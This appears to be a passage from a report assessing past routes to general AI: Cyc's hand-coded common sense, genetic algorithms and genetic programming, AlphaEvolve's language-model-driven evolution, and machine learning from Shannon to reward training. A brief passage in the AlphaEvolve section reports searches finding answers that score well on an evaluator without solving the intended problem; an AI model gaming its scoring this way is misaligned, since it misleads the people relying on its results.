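Schank had learned from experience how much work it takes to give a program knowledge. His group's program FRUMP covered about fifty subjects and picked out the gist of roughly 75% of the news stories on them. A year of paid work adding more knowledge made it only slightly more robust. Its successor ATRANS read only bank messages about money transfers, yet it took about thirty person-years, including a great deal of work on details such as abbreviations of bank names. Schank warned that a program able to handle fifty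 examples is usually more than ten times the size of one that can handle five. If the same was true of common sense, Cyc's budget was much too small.

### What became of Cyc

Liu collected the forecasts that Lenat and his colleagues made over the years:

| Date | Cyc's size | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Just begun | 30,000 encyclopedia articles entered by 1993 |
| About 1990 | About 1 million assertions | Enough knowledge to start learning by itself by 1995 |
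| 1995 | About 1 million, re-entered in a new logical language | Learning by reading and discovery within ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million | 100 million by 2007, and all human knowledge by 2011 |

In *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (MIT Technology Review, 2016), Lenat said that Cyc was ready for commercial use, partly because of its "doneness", and that most of what was left to add belonged to specialities such as finance or oncology. By Liu's count, Cyc had reached about 30 million assertions by the early 2020s, after 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million, or about $7 per assertion. The project had taken ten times the labour and four times the money estimated in 1987.

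Cyc did find paying customers. Lenat turned the project into a company, Cycorp, in the mid-1990s, and over the next decade US government agencies supplied about half its revenue. Cycorp built them a terrorism database covering more than 2,000 people and 6,500 attacks, which analysts could query in restricted English. At the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc helped researchers turn questions about heart surgery into database searches. An oil company used it to predict breakdowns at pumping stations.

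These were ordinary jobs for expert systems and database software, and Liu found no evidence that Cyc's common sense gave it an advantage in them. But Lenat said that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the Cleveland Clinic's questions were already in its knowledge base. If so, Cyc could reuse knowledge entered for other purposes in a new field, which isolated expert systems could not do. Outsiders had no good way to check this claim. In 2015, Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, both sympathetic to symbolic AI, complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc.

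### Why the crossover did not come

To learn by reading, Cyc had to translate English into its own logical language. Translating the logic into English was fairly easy, and Cycorp had that working by about 2000. Reading English is harder because it leaves so much unsaid. When a box is in a pen or ink is in a pen, readers can tell which kind of pen is meant because they know how big things are. Cyc's store was meant to supply such knowledge. Yet in 2006, when Cycorp's staff tested a system that translated English into logic and used Cyc to check the results, only about half of its output was correct. A program that learned with that accuracy would fill its store with errors, which would then cause it to misread later text. People therefore kept checking each new assertion by hand, as *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) acknowledges.

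According to Lenat, the store was nearly complete by 2015 and the remaining obstacle was language understanding. But under the original plan, enough common knowledge was supposed to make language understanding possible. Either it required far more knowledge than he thought, or reading depends heavily on something other than this kind of knowledge. Liu suspects the second, because much of what sentences convey may not fit into logical statements. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, reached a similar but kinder conclusion. He never managed to use Cyc himself, but called it a "magnificent experiment" that had shown the need for more than logic.

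Cyc's design also raises doubts about the third premise, that intelligence requires no new methods of reasoning. Its general-purpose reasoner was too slow for such a large store of knowledge, so the staff wrote faster ones for particular kinds of problem. There were two specialised reasoners in 1986, twenty by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. In 2010 the staff switched off the most general reasoner. Lenat could reply that each reasoner is itself knowledge about how to think, but then any new method would count as knowledge, and the premise would be nearly impossible to refute.

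### Were expert systems a step toward AGI?

Expert systems are not a component of language models, because a language model does not reach its answers by applying a list of hand-written rules. They are not much of an ancestor either, since language models came out of neural networks and statistical work on text, which Lenat dismissed for decades as attempts to get a "free lunch". The builders of language models also found that a general system needs very broad knowledge, but they did not have to learn this from Feigenbaum. There is no sign that expert systems were an important tool for building language models.

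The successes of MYCIN and XCON were weak evidence that hand-coded knowledge could lead to general intelligence. Lenat and Feigenbaum themselves estimated that many useful jobs need only 50 to 1,000 rules for competent performance, so success at such jobs was likely whether or not anyone could collect and use a million concepts. Cyc provided much better evidence because it tested the next stage directly. Its failure to start learning by itself is evidence against the hand-coded route, because that failure is more likely if the route cannot lead to general intelligence than if it can. It is not evidence that AGI is far away, since other routes existed.

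### Language models as another route to common knowledge

Language models now do much of what Lenat wanted from common sense. If someone describes a ten-year-old car with reddish spots to a current chatbot, it will suggest rust, even though nobody wrote a rule for this.

Lenat and Feigenbaum had considered this route and rejected it. Their list of things that researchers wished were true includes "If only our neural net were big enough." They argued that a learner who starts with little knowledge learns slowly, and they were right in that language models need far more text than any person could read. But computers can process text fast enough to make up for slow learning. GPT-3 began training with no knowledge of the world and learned by reading from the start, whereas Cyc was supposed to reach that stage only after people had spent a decade entering knowledge by hand.

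A network can learn from text what writers leave out. Few books say that half a table is not a table, but people choose their words with such facts in mind. They write about cutting a piece of butter in two and using one half, and about sawing through a table and ruining it. A network that learns to predict both kinds of sentence has to pick up this difference between butter and tables in some form.

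Winograd schemas test this kind of knowledge. In the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", a reader has to work out that "they" refers to the councilmen. Changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it refer to the demonstrators. Lenat regarded these puzzles as a test of real understanding, and in March 2020 he was still pointing out that language models scored poorly on WinoGrande, a large collection of them. Three years later OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had answered 87.5% correctly, compared with about 94% for people.

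The 1987 argument's second premise, that unexpected problems call for broad knowledge, therefore looks sound, but the belief that people had to enter that knowledge by hand was wrong. It is less clear whether general intelligence is *mostly* stored knowledge. Schank had written that there is "no intelligence without real, and changeable, knowledge". His complaint about rule-based systems also applies to GPT-5, which had broad knowledge but could not store new long-term memories.

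### Lenat and Marcus's proposal

People can read and dispute an expert system's rules, which is still an advantage over a language model, whose knowledge is spread across billions of weights. Lenat and Marcus proposed combining Cyc with a language model. Lenat was dying, and Marcus recalls in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* that he pleaded to get the paper out as soon as possible. It appeared a month before his death. In it, they list 16 things that a trustworthy AI should be able to do, and argue that language models fall short because their training makes their answers plausible but doesn't make them correct. The model would use ordinary text to suggest new assertions for Cyc. Cyc would reject the model's false statements and carry out long chains of deduction, recording where each step came from.

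Liu sees a contradiction here. Lenat had always said that translating English into logic requires common sense, and that a neural network cannot learn common sense from scratch. If a language model can do the translation, it already has much of what Cyc was built to provide. A defender could answer that a model may understand single sentences well enough to translate them and still make mistakes in a long argument. Cyc would then still be useful for checking the model's work, a much smaller role than the one Lenat planned in 1984.

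The combination has not caught on. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) adopts Lenat and Marcus's list and adds two items, but it recommends a simpler logical reasoner because Cyc is proprietary and complex. The paper still describes language models as untrustworthy and brittle. Meanwhile, the models have become much better at reasoning without Cyc. The gold-medal results at mathematical olympiads that the San Diego academics cite are hard to reconcile with Lenat and Marcus's view that such systems match patterns and do not reason.

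A model's reasoning can be hard to audit even when its results are good, so there is still a case for a separate checker. The checker may not need Cyc's 30 million assertions, though. In a field with exact rules, a small formal system may be enough, as in AlphaGeometry, which pairs a language model with a program that makes deductions in geometry.

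## Genetic algorithms: can evolutionary search produce general intelligence?

Cyc's staff tried to write down what an intelligent adult knows. Evolution produced intelligent adults without anyone writing anything down, so another possible route to AGI is to copy the process that made people intelligent. With genetic algorithms, the argument runs:

1. Evolution produced general intelligence through blind variation and selection.
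2. Genetic algorithms also search through variation and selection.
3. Computers will before long be able to do as much of this search as evolution did.
4. So genetic algorithms will before long be able to produce general intelligence.

Nobody in this debate disputes that human intelligence evolved. Skeptics question how well genetic algorithms search, how much computing power they would need to produce general intelligence, and whether evolution on Earth produced it only through extraordinary luck.

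### Holland's schema theorem

John Holland used schemas to explain mathematically why genetic algorithms should search well. A schema is a pattern with some positions fixed and the rest open. For example, `11********` matches every ten-bit string that starts with two ones. Any ten-bit string matches 1,024 schemas, because each of its bits can be either fixed or left open. Scoring one string therefore gives a little information about all 1,024, an effect Holland called implicit parallelism.

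His theorem gives a minimum for how many strings will match a schema in the next generation, on average:

m(t+1) ≥ m(t) × (f/F) × [1 − pc × d/(l − 1) − o × pm]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m(t) | Number of strings in generation t that match the schema |
| m(t+1) | Expected number in the next generation |
| f | Average fitness of the matching strings |
| F | Average fitness of the whole population |
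| pc | Probability that a chosen string undergoes crossover |
| d | Distance between the schema's first and last fixed positions |
| l | Length of the strings |
| o | Number of fixed positions in the schema |
| pm | Probability that mutation flips any one bit |

The ratio f/F compares the schema's fitness with the average. The term in brackets accounts for the chance that crossover or mutation breaks the schema. Crossover can cut a ten-bit string in nine places, but a cut can break the schema only if it falls between the fixed positions. Mutation breaks the schema if it flips one of the fixed bits.

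Suppose the strings have ten bits, the matching ones are 20% fitter than average, pc is 0.7 and pm is 0.01. For `11********`, which has two fixed bits next to each other, o is 2 and d is 1:

1.2 × [1 − 0.7 × 1/9 − 2 × 0.01] ≈ 1.08

The pattern should grow by at least 8% a generation. In `1*1*******` the fixed bits are one place further apart, so d is 2 and the result is about 0.99. Under the theorem, the pattern could then shrink by about 1% a generation, despite its higher fitness. If the fixed bits are at opposite ends of the string, the result is 0.34.

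Compact patterns therefore have a large advantage. Holland's "building block hypothesis" is that genetic algorithms work by finding short, fit patterns and joining them into longer ones. The schema theorem doesn't prove this. White (2014), in *An Overview of Schema Theory*, points out that the theorem accounts for how crossover breaks patterns apart but not for how it joins them. The theorem also applies only one generation ahead, and a fit pattern's advantage shrinks as it spreads and raises the population's average fitness.

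In *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, Altenberg (1995) went further and argued that the schema theorem has no implications for how well a genetic algorithm performs. The usual interpretation assumes that fit parents tend to have fit children, but whether they do depends on the problem. If every string had a random score, the theorem would still hold, but breeding from the best strings would be no better than guessing. Riccardo Poli later derived exact versions that also count the patterns crossover creates. White thinks Poli answered the theorem's critics, but even an exact count of patterns doesn't show that a genetic algorithm will beat a simpler method.

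### The royal road experiments

In the early 1990s Holland tested this with Stephanie Forrest and Melanie Mitchell. They designed a problem to suit genetic algorithms and called it a "royal road". Each candidate solution is a string of 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. A block earns eight points if it is all ones and nothing otherwise. They expected the genetic algorithm to find complete blocks in different strings and combine them through crossover.

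In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest compared a genetic algorithm with much simpler methods that work on one string at a time. One of these, random-mutation hill climbing, flips a random bit and keeps the change unless the score falls. Over 200 runs, it needed an average of 6,179 evaluations to find the perfect string, while the genetic algorithm needed an average of 61,334.

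Two other hill climbers, which accepted a change only if it raised the score, never found the answer within 256,000 evaluations. In *Fitness Landscapes*, Mitchell and Forrest attribute the difference to plateaus, stretches where a change doesn't affect the score. Most single-bit flips on the royal road have no effect, so a method has to keep changes that don't raise the score before it can complete another block.

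The genetic algorithm was slow partly because of "hitchhiking". When a string completes a block, the algorithm copies it many times because of its high score, including any zeros in its other blocks. Soon most strings have the same zeros in the same places, and crossover between them can't replace those zeros with ones.

Mitchell and colleagues also analysed an idealised genetic algorithm that recognises each good block and saves it. By their formula, it would need only about 700 evaluations. This method is useless in practice because it needs the answer in advance, but it shows how much crossover could contribute. They then doubled the length of the string and changed the scoring to slow selection. The real genetic algorithm reached the third of four levels about twice as often as the hill climber on this version. Neither method reached the fourth within a million evaluations.

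Sudholt (2014) later proved, in *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms*, that crossover can help with the teaching problem of finding a string of all ones. On long strings, it makes a common family of genetic algorithms at least twice as fast as any evolutionary method that uses only standard mutation. When a mutation corrects one bit and spoils another, the score stays the same, but a genetic algorithm can keep both the old and new strings and cross them to get the good bit from each.

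Some artificial problems show a far bigger gap. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) describes one, constructed by Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener, that takes polynomial time with crossover but exponential time with mutation alone, meaning that the time multiplies as the string gets longer. But Sudholt also cites a proof that one very basic genetic algorithm, if its population is small, takes exponential time even to find a string of all ones, because the strings' scores are so similar that selection becomes almost random. Small changes in design can decide whether a genetic algorithm works at all, so its resemblance to evolution is a poor reason to expect it to produce what evolution has.

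### Koza's evolved programs

John Koza, at Stanford, applied the same method to computer programs, an approach called genetic programming. Crossover swaps pieces of code between two parent programs. If the parents are (x × x) + 3 and 2 × (x − 1), swapping the 3 with the (x − 1) gives (x × x) + (x − 1) and 2 × 3. The fitness function then runs each child and scores what it does.

In a talk, *Routine Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence by Means of Genetic Programming*, Koza counted 36 results that could compete with human work. In 14 cases, genetic programming had produced something that infringed a 20th-century patent or did the same job as the patented invention. Koza (2010) found that the results had become more complex as computers became faster, and predicted that they would become more frequent.

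Matching a patented invention is a good test because a human inventor had already thought the design worth protecting. But skill at evolving a circuit did not carry over to other problems. People had to write a new fitness function for each problem and restart the search, so the method could be applied widely but did not produce a generally intelligent program.

### Szabo's objection

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who had worked extensively with evolutionary algorithms, took a less favourable view of the same record in 2011. By his count, Koza had found about twenty useful inventions in about twenty years, largely in electronics, where simulators are accurate. Szabo's argument can be put in three steps:

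1. An evolutionary search can learn only what its fitness function measures.
2. For a problem in the real world, the fitness function has to simulate the relevant part of the world.
3. Computers can simulate only a few simple parts of the world accurately.

Evolutionary search will therefore do well on those few parts and badly elsewhere. Szabo applied this argument to using genetic programming to evolve better genetic programming. Scoring a new search method requires knowing how well its future runs would go, and nobody can simulate those runs without running them. He considered the idea useless for this reason and expected gradual improvements from AI, with no runaway improvement.

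The amount of computation is certainly a problem. If one search takes 61,334 evaluations, as on the royal road, testing 61,334 search methods on it once each takes about 3.8 billion evaluations. The idea can still be useful because researchers can test methods on short problems and keep the ones that do well, though a method that does well on short problems may do badly on long ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that tests changes to its own code, works in roughly this way.

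The second step also has exceptions. A computer can measure how fast a program runs by running it, or check whether a list of numbers satisfies an equation, without simulating anything. Szabo's objection is much stronger for a task like running a hospital, where a realistic trial is slow and mistakes have serious consequences. Natural evolution tested organisms in the real world, so it needed no simulation.

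In the mailing-list post *Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1998) had also doubted that anyone would breed whole AIs. Evolution needs a large population, and he thought it implausible that people would have the resources to run a thousand evolving AIs before they had enough to build one that improved itself. He expected evolutionary methods to be small parts inside an AI.

### What it would cost to repeat evolution

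Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, tried to estimate the computing needed for evolution's search. They counted only nervous systems, since an engineer with an electricity supply doesn't have to evolve the chemistry of living cells. Most of the world's neurons belong to small animals. If there are about 10<sup>19</sup> insects and each has 10<sup>5</sup> neurons, as a fruit fly does, then insects have 10<sup>24</sup> neurons in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to allow for other animals.

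Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years, so to repeat their evolution in one year a computer would have to run about 10<sup>9</sup> times faster than nature. A very simple simulation of one neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. The total is:

10<sup>25</sup> neurons × 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>3</sup> = 10<sup>37</sup> operations per second

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating the evolution of nervous systems in one year would take 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The least demanding neurons they mention actually work out at about 10<sup>34</sup>. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote managed 10<sup>16</sup>. They assumed that computers become ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, which would bring this to about 10<sup>31</sup> after a century. That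 is still only a millionth of the roughly 10<sup>37</sup> needed for their simple neuron model.

An engineer could avoid much of evolution's waste. Much of natural selection acts on traits such as immune systems, and it often works against intelligence because larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature. An engineer could select for intelligence alone, using tests of gradually increasing difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom thought this could reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude, but they had no basis for saying whether it was 5, 10 or 25. Simulating bodies and surroundings would require more computation, though a simple artificial world might be enough. They doubted that the savings would be large enough for genetic algorithms to repeat what evolution did.

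They also considered a version of the argument that doesn't depend on genetic algorithms. If a blind process could find general intelligence, the problem is probably not extremely hard, and clever engineers should be able to solve it some other way. This version needs no estimate of computing power, but it still assumes that evolution did not need extraordinary luck.

### Was human evolution a fluke?

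A selection effect undermines that assumption. Even if intelligent life evolved on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets that have life, the inhabitants of that planet would find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved almost everywhere. On this reasoning, the fact that people exist is not evidence of how likely evolution is to produce intelligence.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is right. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people, and if it lands tails, a thousand. Each person wakes in a separate room, knowing the setup but not how the coin landed. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who exist, so heads and tails remain equally likely. The self-indication assumption adds that a person's existence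 is evidence that there are many observers, which makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads.

Self-indication overwhelmingly supports the view that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, because there would be far more observers like us if that view were true. Many people will be suspicious of such a strong conclusion about biology that needs hardly any biological evidence. Without self-indication, the evidence has to come from facts that the selection effect doesn't guarantee we would observe.

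Fairly clever animals evolved several times. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses developed memory and tool use separately. Crows also developed these abilities separately. Human observers would exist whether or not octopuses were clever, so this is evidence that getting from a primitive nervous system to a fairly capable brain isn't extremely hard. It doesn't show whether the first nervous systems were a fluke, because all these animals inherited them from the same ancestor. It also doesn't show how hard it is to get from crow-level to human-level intelligence, which evolution has done only once as far as anyone knows.

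The timing of human evolution is another clue. If many burglars each have an hour to pick a series of very difficult locks, those who succeed are likely to finish closer to the end of the hour the more locks there are. Earth probably had around a billion years of habitable time left when people appeared. Robin Hanson calculated that if human evolution required seven extremely improbable steps, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so this early. This counts strongly against hundreds of such steps, but a few are entirely possible.

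Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but does not defeat it. Evolution therefore still gives moderate support to the claim that engineers can build general intelligence by some method. Doing so with genetic algorithms faces a separate and much larger problem, the amount of computation it would require.

### Language models inside an evolutionary loop

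Evolutionary search became much more useful when researchers stopped relying on random changes. In January 2024, Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at DeepMind and elsewhere described FunSearch in *Nature*. It used a language model to write new versions of a single function. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can work on whole codebases. The user gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applied AlphaEvolve to mathematics, describes the evaluator as the fitness function and the language model as the source of mutations.

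Suppose the aim is to multiply large matrices (grids of numbers) as fast as possible. One cycle, with invented timings, goes like this:

1. The software picks a program from its database, say one that takes 100 milliseconds, and puts it into a prompt.
2. The language model suggests a change to the code, such as splitting the matrices into larger blocks.
3. The software compiles the new program and runs it. If it crashes or gives wrong answers, the software discards it.
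4. The evaluator measures the new program's time at 94 milliseconds.
5. The new program is correct and among the fastest, so the software adds it to the database for use in later prompts.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which describes this cycle for code that computes on encrypted data, adds that the database has to balance high scores with variety. One way is to divide the programs into "islands" that evolve mostly separately. Another, called MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one. Both help prevent one early success from taking over, as happened with the genetic algorithm on the royal road.

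The language model helps most in the second step. A random edit to a working program usually breaks it, but a model trained on a great deal of human code can suggest changes that a programmer might try, so the search wastes far fewer evaluations.

### What AlphaEvolve has achieved

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement of the system, reports these results:

| Problem | Result |
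|---|---|
| Assigning work to computers in Google's data centres | Recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources |
| A matrix-multiplication routine in Google's Gemini models | 23% faster, which cuts Gemini's training time by 1% |
| FlashAttention, a routine that many language models use | Up to 32.5% faster |
| Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers | 48 multiplications, one fewer than with Volker Strassen's 1969 method |
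| More than 50 open problems in mathematics | Matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20% |

Gemini also generates AlphaEvolve's suggestions, so the system helped speed up the training of the models it runs on. Szabo had expected gradual improvements like this, mostly in areas where computers can test the results. But his conclusion about using evolution to improve evolution seems too strong, because improving the source of mutations is one way to improve the search.

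A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing Google's next AI chips. In two days, the system had found better rules for managing a computer's cache, which had previously taken people months. Outside computing, it improved a program for correcting DNA-sequencing errors, which reduced mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It also enabled a neural network to find workable solutions to over 88% of power-grid problems, up from 14%. Google Cloud offered AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025 and made it generally available in July 2026, according to an updated announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

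People still have to work out what the search should reward. Google DeepMind set up most of its mathematical experiments with AlphaEvolve in hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use the system for mathematical discovery, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scores that would lead it to valid solutions. A first evaluator can be quick to write, but the search may then find answers that score well without solving the intended problem, and the experts have to revise their instructions.

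Other groups have built similar systems. The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so the approach doesn't depend on Google's software. *CVEvolve* (2026) searches for ways to process unstructured scientific data. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites another successor, EvoX (March 2026), whose subtitle, "Meta-Evolution for Automated Discovery", suggests that it tries to improve the evolutionary process itself.

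### Component, ancestor, indicator or tool?

Today's language models learn by gradient descent, and genetic algorithms are neither a component nor an important ancestor of them. Genetic algorithms are clearly an ancestor of AlphaEvolve, which kept the population, the fitness function and selection but replaced random mutation with a language model. If a future AGI uses a loop like AlphaEvolve's to solve problems, evolutionary search will be one of its components.

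The record of evolutionary search is weak evidence of how close AGI is. Koza's inventions and AlphaEvolve's algorithms both came from problems that a computer can score automatically, and success on those problems was likely whether AGI was near or far. AlphaEvolve also doesn't support the original argument from evolution. That argument was about blind search, and AlphaEvolve works as well as it does because its mutations come from a model trained on human work.

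The evidence is strongest for evolutionary search as a tool for developing other AI systems. Google has used it to design chips for AI and to train Gemini faster, and Gemini is a much more general system than anything Koza evolved. The measured reduction in training time is only 1% so far, and it would take about 70 successive reductions of that size to halve the training time.

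## Machine learning: from one program per task to general models

The language model inside AlphaEvolve is a product of machine learning. For decades, machine learning also produced one program per task. Today's general models still learn in two of its oldest ways, by predicting text, as Claude Shannon did by hand in the 1940s, and by learning from a score, as Arthur Samuel's checkers program did in the 1950s. The biggest changes since then are a new kind of network, much broader training data and far more computing power.

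### Predicting text, from Shannon to GPT-3

In 1948 Shannon generated English text without deciding what to write. He picked a word from a book, opened the book at another page, read until he found the same word, and copied the word after it. Then he looked for that new word on another page, and so on. The result began "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer". Each pair of neighbouring words is plausible, but the sentence has no topic because each word depends only on the one before it.

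Three years later Shannon published an experiment on how well people predict text. A volunteer guessed a 129-character passage one character at a time, learning the right answer after each mistake, and got 89 characters right. In another version people knew the previous 100 characters, and Shannon used the results to estimate that each new letter of English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, the figure would be 4.75 bits. People predict this well because they know the language and the subject, so a program that predicted equally well would probably need much of the same knowledge.

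From the 1970s, engineers at IBM and elsewhere used word counts to help computers recognise speech. The program has to choose between transcriptions that sound alike, and it favours the one with the likelier words. Suppose "cup of" occurs 100 times in its training text, followed 50 times by "coffee", 25 times by "tea" and 25 times by something else. The program then gives "coffee" a probability of 0.5 and "tea" a probability of 0.25. The usual measure of its error on each word is the loss:

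loss = −log<sub>2</sub>(probability given to the word that came next)

The loss is 2 bits if the next word is "tea" and 1 bit if it is "coffee". If "soup" never followed "cup of" in the training text, its probability would be zero and its loss infinite, so engineers reserve a little probability for words that never appeared there.

Today's language models are first trained to minimise the same loss, but on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and by gradient descent instead of counting. When a model gives the right token a probability of 0.25, training raises that token's score in proportion to the remaining 0.75 and lowers every other token's score in proportion to the probability the model gave it.

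Counting works poorly for longer word sequences because most of them never appear in the training text. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences. Counts for "cup of" also don't help predict what follows "mug of". In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in Montreal published a neural network that represents each word by a list of adjustable numbers. Words with similar uses end up with similar numbers, so what the network learns from sentences about cups also applies to mugs.

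Bengio's network used only a few preceding words. Later "recurrent" networks went through a text word by word and kept a running summary, but they tended to lose details from far back, and the computer could not start on one word until it had finished the last. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, which largely solved both problems with an operation called attention. Here is how a transformer might predict the word after "The tea was too hot, so Maria left it to":

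1. The network calculates three lists of numbers for each word, called a query, a key and a value.
2. It multiplies the query of the last word, "to", by the key of every word so far, which gives each word a score.
3. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. In this invented case "hot" gets 0.5, "tea" gets 0.3 and the other words share 0.2.
4. It adds up the words' values in those proportions and passes the result on to the next layer.

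The last position now carries information about hot tea, which makes "cool" a likely next word. A program that counts three-word sequences would have to predict the next word from "it to" alone. During training, the computer can do these calculations for every word of a passage at once, which suits modern chips.

Text prediction had been a part of other programs, but it turned out to be a way of doing many tasks by itself. A model can translate a word, for example, by predicting what follows "The French for cheese is". OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, still needed extra training for each task, but GPT-3 often did not. Laboratories went on adjusting the transformer's details but kept the objective of predicting the next token. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs well-known AI tests, slightly overstates this continuity. It says that after the transformer,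 results kept improving purely through more data and computing, with no further changes of architecture.

### Learning from a score, from checkers to reasoning

Samuel's program, written at IBM, scored a checkers position by adding up features such as the number of pieces and control of the centre, each multiplied by a weight. To learn, it scored a position directly and scored it again by looking several moves ahead. It treated the second score as more reliable and adjusted the weights to bring the first score closer to it. Scoring every position as zero would also make the two agree, so Samuel fixed the weight for being ahead in pieces. In 1959 he reported that, in 8 to 10 hours of play, a computer could learn to beat the person who programmed it. But the program chose its features from a list of 38 that Samuel had written, and he had found no satisfactory way for it to invent its own.

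In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, replaced the list of weighted features with a neural network that estimated the chance of winning at backgammon. His program, TD-Gammon, moved each estimate toward the next one:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (next estimate − old estimate)

If the network's estimated chance of winning is 0.50 before a move and 0.60 after it, a step size of 0.1 changes the first estimate to 0.51. At the end of the game, the actual result (1 or 0) replaces the next estimate. Over many games, the results also change the estimates for earlier moves.

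Given only the board position and the rules, the network became about as good as Tesauro's previous program, which had relied on hand-made features and expert moves. Adding those features improved it further. A later version, trained on 1.5 million games against itself, lost a 40-game series to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

DeepMind's arcade-game programs, published in *Nature* in 2015, worked from the screen image and needed no hand-made features. DeepMind used the same design and settings for 49 games but trained a new network for each one.

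Laboratories now apply this kind of learning to language models that have already learned to predict text. For InstructGPT, in 2022, OpenAI paid people to compare answers, then trained a second network to give each answer a score that matched their choices. The formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is:

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(score of A − score of B)</sup>)

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 73%. OpenAI then trained the language model to produce answers with high scores. People preferred the answers of a version trained this way, with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers, to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times as large.

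A computer can often check answers to mathematics and programming problems directly. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem and only one is right. The right attempt gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the average is 0.25. The right attempt is 0.75 above average, and each of the others is 0.25 below. Training makes the tokens in the right attempt more likely and those in the others less likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a version of this method in 2025 to train a model called R1-Zero, whose accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

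Samuel and Tesauro could start with a program that knew almost nothing, because even random play produces a winner. A language model that started this way would get hardly any reward to learn from, because a random string of tokens almost never solves a mathematics problem. Learning to predict text first gives the model enough knowledge to succeed occasionally. The limit Szabo saw in evolutionary search applies here too, since training by reward is easiest where a computer can score the results. *ARC-AGI-3* similarly describes reasoning models as able to automate fields where they have enough knowledge and an exact measure of correctness.

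### What general models kept and dropped

| Older machine learning | In today's general models |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent and backpropagation | Kept |
| Predicting the next word | Kept, as the first stage of training |
| Learning from a score | Kept, as a later stage |
| Features designed by hand | Dropped, because the network learns its own |
| Tables of word counts | Dropped |
| A separate model for each task | Mostly dropped |
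| A label from a person for every example | Mostly dropped in the first stage |

The transformer was new, and so was training one network on a large share of the public internet before anyone had decided what to use it for. Earlier researchers also worked at a far smaller scale; TD-Gammon's network, for example, had a few dozen hidden units.

Gradient descent and backpropagation are components of today's general models, because no large language model could learn without them. Samuel's and Tesauro's programs are ancestors of these models. OpenAI's training method for InstructGPT still included a network that estimates how well things are going, much as Tesauro's did, though the method in the example with four attempts replaces it with a simple average. Older machine learning has also been a tool for building general models, as when OpenAI used logistic regression, a standard, decades-old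 classification method, to filter the web pages in GPT-3's training text.

The older successes were much poorer indicators. TD-Gammon came close to beating a world champion, but early attempts to repeat the achievement in chess and Go were much less successful, probably partly because dice force a backgammon program to try many different positions.

### Do learning programs only fit one kind of data?

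A long-standing objection to machine learning is that its programs only fit curves to data, as the computer scientist Judea Pearl said of deep learning in 2018. The argument goes like this:

1. A learning program chooses the settings that work best on its training examples.
2. The usual guarantees that it will do well on new examples hold only if those come from the same source, or "distribution".
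3. General intelligence requires coping with situations from new sources.
4. So fitting data, however well, does not produce general intelligence.

The courier program from earlier in the report, for example, learned a price of £3 per kilogram from small parcels. If the courier charges a flat £50 for anything over 10 kg, the program could not learn that from its training data.

The first three premises are sound, but the conclusion does not follow from them. The lack of a guarantee doesn't show that a program will fail. Data can also be so varied that fitting it involves learning how to learn. Internet text contains many passages where a few examples establish a pattern and the next line continues it. To predict that line, a network has to work out the pattern from the examples, and GPT-3 could do this with patterns its users had made up. Only experiments can show whether this ability extends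 far beyond the training data.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

People sometimes cite a theorem as proof that no general learner can exist. Suppose a program has to learn how two switches control a light. The switches have four possible settings, so there are 16 possible rules for when the light is on. The program is given the results for three of the settings. Two rules fit these results, and they disagree about the fourth. If all 16 rules are equally likely, any guess about the fourth setting has a 50% chance of being right, whatever learning method the program uses.

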